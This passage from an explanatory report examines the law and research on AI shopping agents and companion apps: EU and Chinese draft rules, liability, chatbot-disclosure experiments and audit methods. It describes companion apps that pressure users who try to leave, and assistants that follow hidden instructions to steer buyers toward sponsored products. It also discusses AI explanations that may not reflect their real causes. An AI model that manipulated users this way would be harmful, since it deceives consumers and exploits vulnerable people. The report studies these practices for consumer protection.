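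Article 50's duty to identify an AI is far easier to enforce because it requires no proof of harm. It is also easy to satisfy, since a companion can tell its user that it is an AI and still make emotional appeals such as "I missed you."

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to negotiate it before it can become law. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Digitalregeln* that the timetable would make it fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

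The proposal would forbid online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the similar rule in the Digital Services Act applies only to platforms. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in cases that affect much of the EU.

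For companion apps, the draft's changed definition of a "transactional decision" may matter as much as the new ban. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the definition includes continuing to use a service. A companion app that begs its user to stay isn't selling anything at that moment, so a company could argue that consumer law doesn't apply. Under the draft, the user's decision to stay would be enough for the law to apply. The draft also recognises that a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, which could help someone who uses a companion app after a bereavement.

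The proposed Digital Fairness Act would expand the list of forbidden practices to 62, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The dark patterns include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. The android that let shirt buyers answer only "yes" did something very similar to the second, but a ban on dark patterns in online interfaces might not apply to a touch screen on a shop counter.

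Two articles deal with agents that make purchases. They apply to software that can make decisions with legal effect without a human, even if the user approves every purchase. On first use, the customer would have to choose whether the agent asks for approval of every contract, only some, such as those above a certain price, or none. The customer could change this setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to state the price, the seller's identity and other basic terms.

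Like approval at checkout, these settings do little to stop an agent that considered 40 kettles from showing its user only the three that pay a commission. The draft also includes a duty to inform consumers, which Dolejš describes as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents" that work for someone else. That duty addresses the conflict of interest more directly, but how much it helps will depend on whether the agent must disclose a commission when it recommends a product or can mention it in its terms of service.

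Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, thinks the new rules fill a gap. Tamim's *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (2025) reports that Busch had warned that the law would already be outdated when it arrived if it assumed that a human always carries out the purchase. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the draft but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) describes the rule on addictive features as a right to switch them off. The criticism fits this rule because people who find a companion hard to leave may also be the least likely to look for the setting.

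### China's draft on human-like services

China's internet regulator addressed companions more directly in draft rules it published for comment in December 2025. The rules would cover AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

It would also forbid providers from obstructing users who want to leave. If a user asked to stop, through a button or a keyword, the service would have to end promptly. This would cover most of the replies in the companion-app audit that ignored a goodbye or demanded an answer, without requiring proof that the user was harmed. Another provision would ban "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. That could apply to an agent that uses affection to sell, but a regulator would still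 have to decide which purchases are unreasonable, and buying a sponsored book that suits the reader probably isn't.

### Who is liable?

An agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so liability has to fall on a person or company behind it. Heckman and Wobbrock distinguished three kinds of liability by what the victim must prove about that person's state of mind. Fraud requires a calculated effort to deceive, such as scripting a character to guarantee a 10% return that depends on the stock market. Negligent misrepresentation requires only that the person should have known the agent would mislead people, and innocent misrepresentation requires only that the agent's conduct tended to mislead.

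The differences matter because there may be no person who wrote the misleading words. If a company trains an assistant on sales records and it learns to leave out cheap cameras, a claimant may have no calculated effort to prove. A negligence claim would be more promising, especially if the company had seen the pattern in its own tests and left the assistant running.

Heckman and Wobbrock then asked who should be responsible, the agent's designer or the company that configures it for a particular shop. The company is the more obvious choice because it writes the sales script and puts the agent in front of customers. The designer may be the better choice if the law places liability on whoever can most cheaply prevent the harm or spread its cost, because the designer decides which safeguards the agent has and understands its dangers best. When an agent adapts to each customer and neither party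 can predict what it will say, courts might hold both responsible. Heckman and Wobbrock expected liability to move towards designers as agents became more sophisticated and profitable.

A Canadian case from 2024 supports the first answer. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay. The case was small and concerned a factual error, so it gives less guidance on advice that is accurate but slanted.

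Lawsuits over companion apps have tested whether designers are responsible for harm to users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims over a teenager's death to proceed against Character Technologies, which ran the app, and Google, which the suit accused of contributing to the technology. Mills reports that companion platforms have since settled five wrongful-death cases. The settlements compensate families but don't decide whether designers are liable. Mills also reports that Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly over age checks. These cases concern safety and privacy rather than selling.

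The shop and the model's maker could share responsibility for a shopping assistant like the one in the book experiments. The shop that wrote the hidden instructions would be the natural defendant, but the maker could protect customers of every shop that uses the model by training it to refuse instructions to hide advertising.

A new EU directive strengthens claims against designers. For products sold from 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so a user might have a claim if a companion app caused them diagnosed depression. It doesn't cover bad purchases, so a customer who overpaid for a camera would have to rely on other laws.

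### Five proposals from 2000

Since lawsuits come after the damage, Heckman and Wobbrock also asked designers to prevent it, with five proposals.

**Transparent agents.** An agent should reveal its intentions, explain its actions when asked, and give users some idea of what it knows about them. LLMs make this harder to guarantee because their explanations of a recommendation are also generated text, which may sound sensible without matching the real cause. Users could rely more on a plain record of which products the assistant considered, which had sponsors, and which facts about them it used.

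**Humble agents.** An agent should admit when it doesn't know something and encourage users to find out where its abilities end. The experiment with Swedish students suggests that expressing doubt may help people decide when to check, but the doubt has to be real.

Heckman and Wobbrock advised against unnecessary realism. They preferred simple drawings that keep users' expectations low, whereas the designers of Rea, the animated estate agent, wanted characters to be as lifelike as possible. This is probably the least useful of the five recommendations for current assistants, since plain text was enough to steer book buyers.

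Designers should weigh any intention to persuade users against a developed set of ethical principles, and remember that they may be liable if users are harmed.

**Serving the user's goals.** The user's safety should come before keeping up the illusion of life. Heckman and Wobbrock suggest that before adding a user profile, a designer should ask whether the user would want the information collected solely to improve the service. A parent may well want an assistant to remember that the children like football, but few customers would want it to record how often they accept the first suggestion.

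Heckman and Wobbrock admitted that the list would be of limited use in the long run. It relies on the designer's good intentions, and the designer's employer may profit from steering users. They also gave no way to measure whether an agent follows the list.

### A machine, or a paid promoter?

Most of the identification laws require an agent to disclose only that it is an AI, not that a company pays it when the customer buys. Knowing that it is an AI helps customers judge what the agent can feel and understand, but experiments suggest that this disclosure affects trust in ways that have little to do with whether the agent deserves it. Disclosing the payment would give customers a reason to compare the agent's advice with someone else's.

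In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025), 160 mostly young Europeans ordered from an invented pizza delivery service by clicking through a chat. For about half of them, the agent's greeting included the words "I am a chatbot". Everything else was the same, and the agent made no mistakes. People who saw those words trusted the company less (4.81 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.26 for the others). The two groups said they were about equally likely to buy (5.06 compared with 5.17), although people who trusted the company less tended to be less inclined to buy.

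A second experiment, with 231 people, also varied the agent's manner. One version wrote formally, while the other had high social presence, using emojis, animated pictures, an informal tone and the user's name.

| Agent's manner | Trust without disclosure | Trust with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Low social presence | 5.35 | 4.23 |
| High social presence | 5.03 | 5.23 |

Disclosure lowered trust in the company behind the formal agent by more than a point. With the friendly agent, trust was slightly higher after disclosure, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Friendliness seems to have offset the effect of learning, or being reminded, that the agent was a machine. It did not raise trust in general, since people who saw no disclosure trusted the company at least as much when the agent was formal.

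The timing of the notice also mattered. In a third experiment, with 214 people, showing a notice before the chat left trust in the company almost unchanged (5.25, compared with 5.26 without any notice). Reminders during the chat lowered trust to 3.82, mostly among people who considered machines inferior to humans. But the reminders used phrases such as "I am a programmed textbot", so the clumsy wording may also have lowered trust.

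De Cicco and colleagues recruited people through social media and excluded those who had not noticed the disclosure, so the effect on ordinary customers may be smaller. No participant received a pizza, and most knew that the pizza service was fictitious.

Evidence from real sales suggests that an early notice can reduce purchases. In a 2019 study that De Cicco and colleagues cite, Xueming Luo and colleagues analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company. Purchases fell by about 80% when the caller disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot. Much of the difference from the pizza experiment may be because an unexpected sales call is easy to end, whereas people in the experiment had already agreed to order.

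Companies therefore have a commercial reason to hide that a seller is a machine, and a legal duty to disclose it removes that temptation. But the duty can also encourage them to make the agent friendlier, which De Cicco and colleagues recommend to firms that have to disclose. A company can follow this advice without breaking any of the identification laws, and its customers then receive an accurate notice from an agent designed to reduce the notice's effect.

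A notice that an agent is a machine protects users little, because it lowers trust in good and bad agents alike. The pizza agent, for example, worked perfectly and had nothing to hide, so people who trusted its company less gained nothing. A notice about payment is better targeted because it applies only where there is a conflict of interest, but a small label seems too weak. A more specific message might work better, such as "The shop earns more if you choose the first of these, and I have not looked at other shops." Researchers could test it by measuring users' choices rather than their trust.

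### Keeping advice apart from advertising

A company could also remove the conflict of interest instead of disclosing it. One part of the system would choose and describe products without information about who has paid, and advertisements would appear in a separate space with text from the advertiser. OpenAI has promised something like this for ChatGPT, saying that advertisements do not influence the answers.

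The book experiments offer some evidence that separation would help, because most of the steering came from instructing the model to persuade and little came from listing sponsored books first. A platform could therefore sell a visible position and still forbid the model to write slanted comparisons, though it would give up the extra sales that make those comparisons valuable to advertisers.

Separation can fail even when everyone follows the rule. If a company trains the adviser to maximise revenue, the model may learn to favour products with high margins even if it never sees a list of sponsors. The training goal has to be separate from revenue too, for example by rewarding the adviser when customers keep what they bought and are still satisfied a month later.

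### Audits and goodbyes

Outsiders can't confirm from a few conversations that a shopping assistant favours sponsors. An auditor with access to the system could run the same request many times, with one product sponsored in half the runs and its rival sponsored in the other half. If the assistant writes more caveats about whichever product lacks a sponsor, it is favouring sponsors. The auditor wouldn't have to decide which product is better, and the test would catch faint praise that isn't evident from any single sentence. The auditor would need the company's hidden instructions and a way to switch sponsorship on and off, which few companies are likely to offer unless a regulator requires it.

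Pressure at the end of a conversation is easier to check. A company could limit its agent to one reply to a goodbye, without asking a question, hinting that it has more to say or showing distress. Auditors could test this from outside the company, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The rule should cover appeals to curiosity as well as pleading, since hinting at "one more thing" was the most effective tactic.

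Such a rule needs an exception for safety. When a user has been talking about suicide, a goodbye may be a warning, and a companion that politely closes the chat could do great harm. The agent should then be free to ask whether the user is safe and offer a crisis line. To prevent misuse of this exception, a company could record what triggered each such reply and let auditors read a sample.
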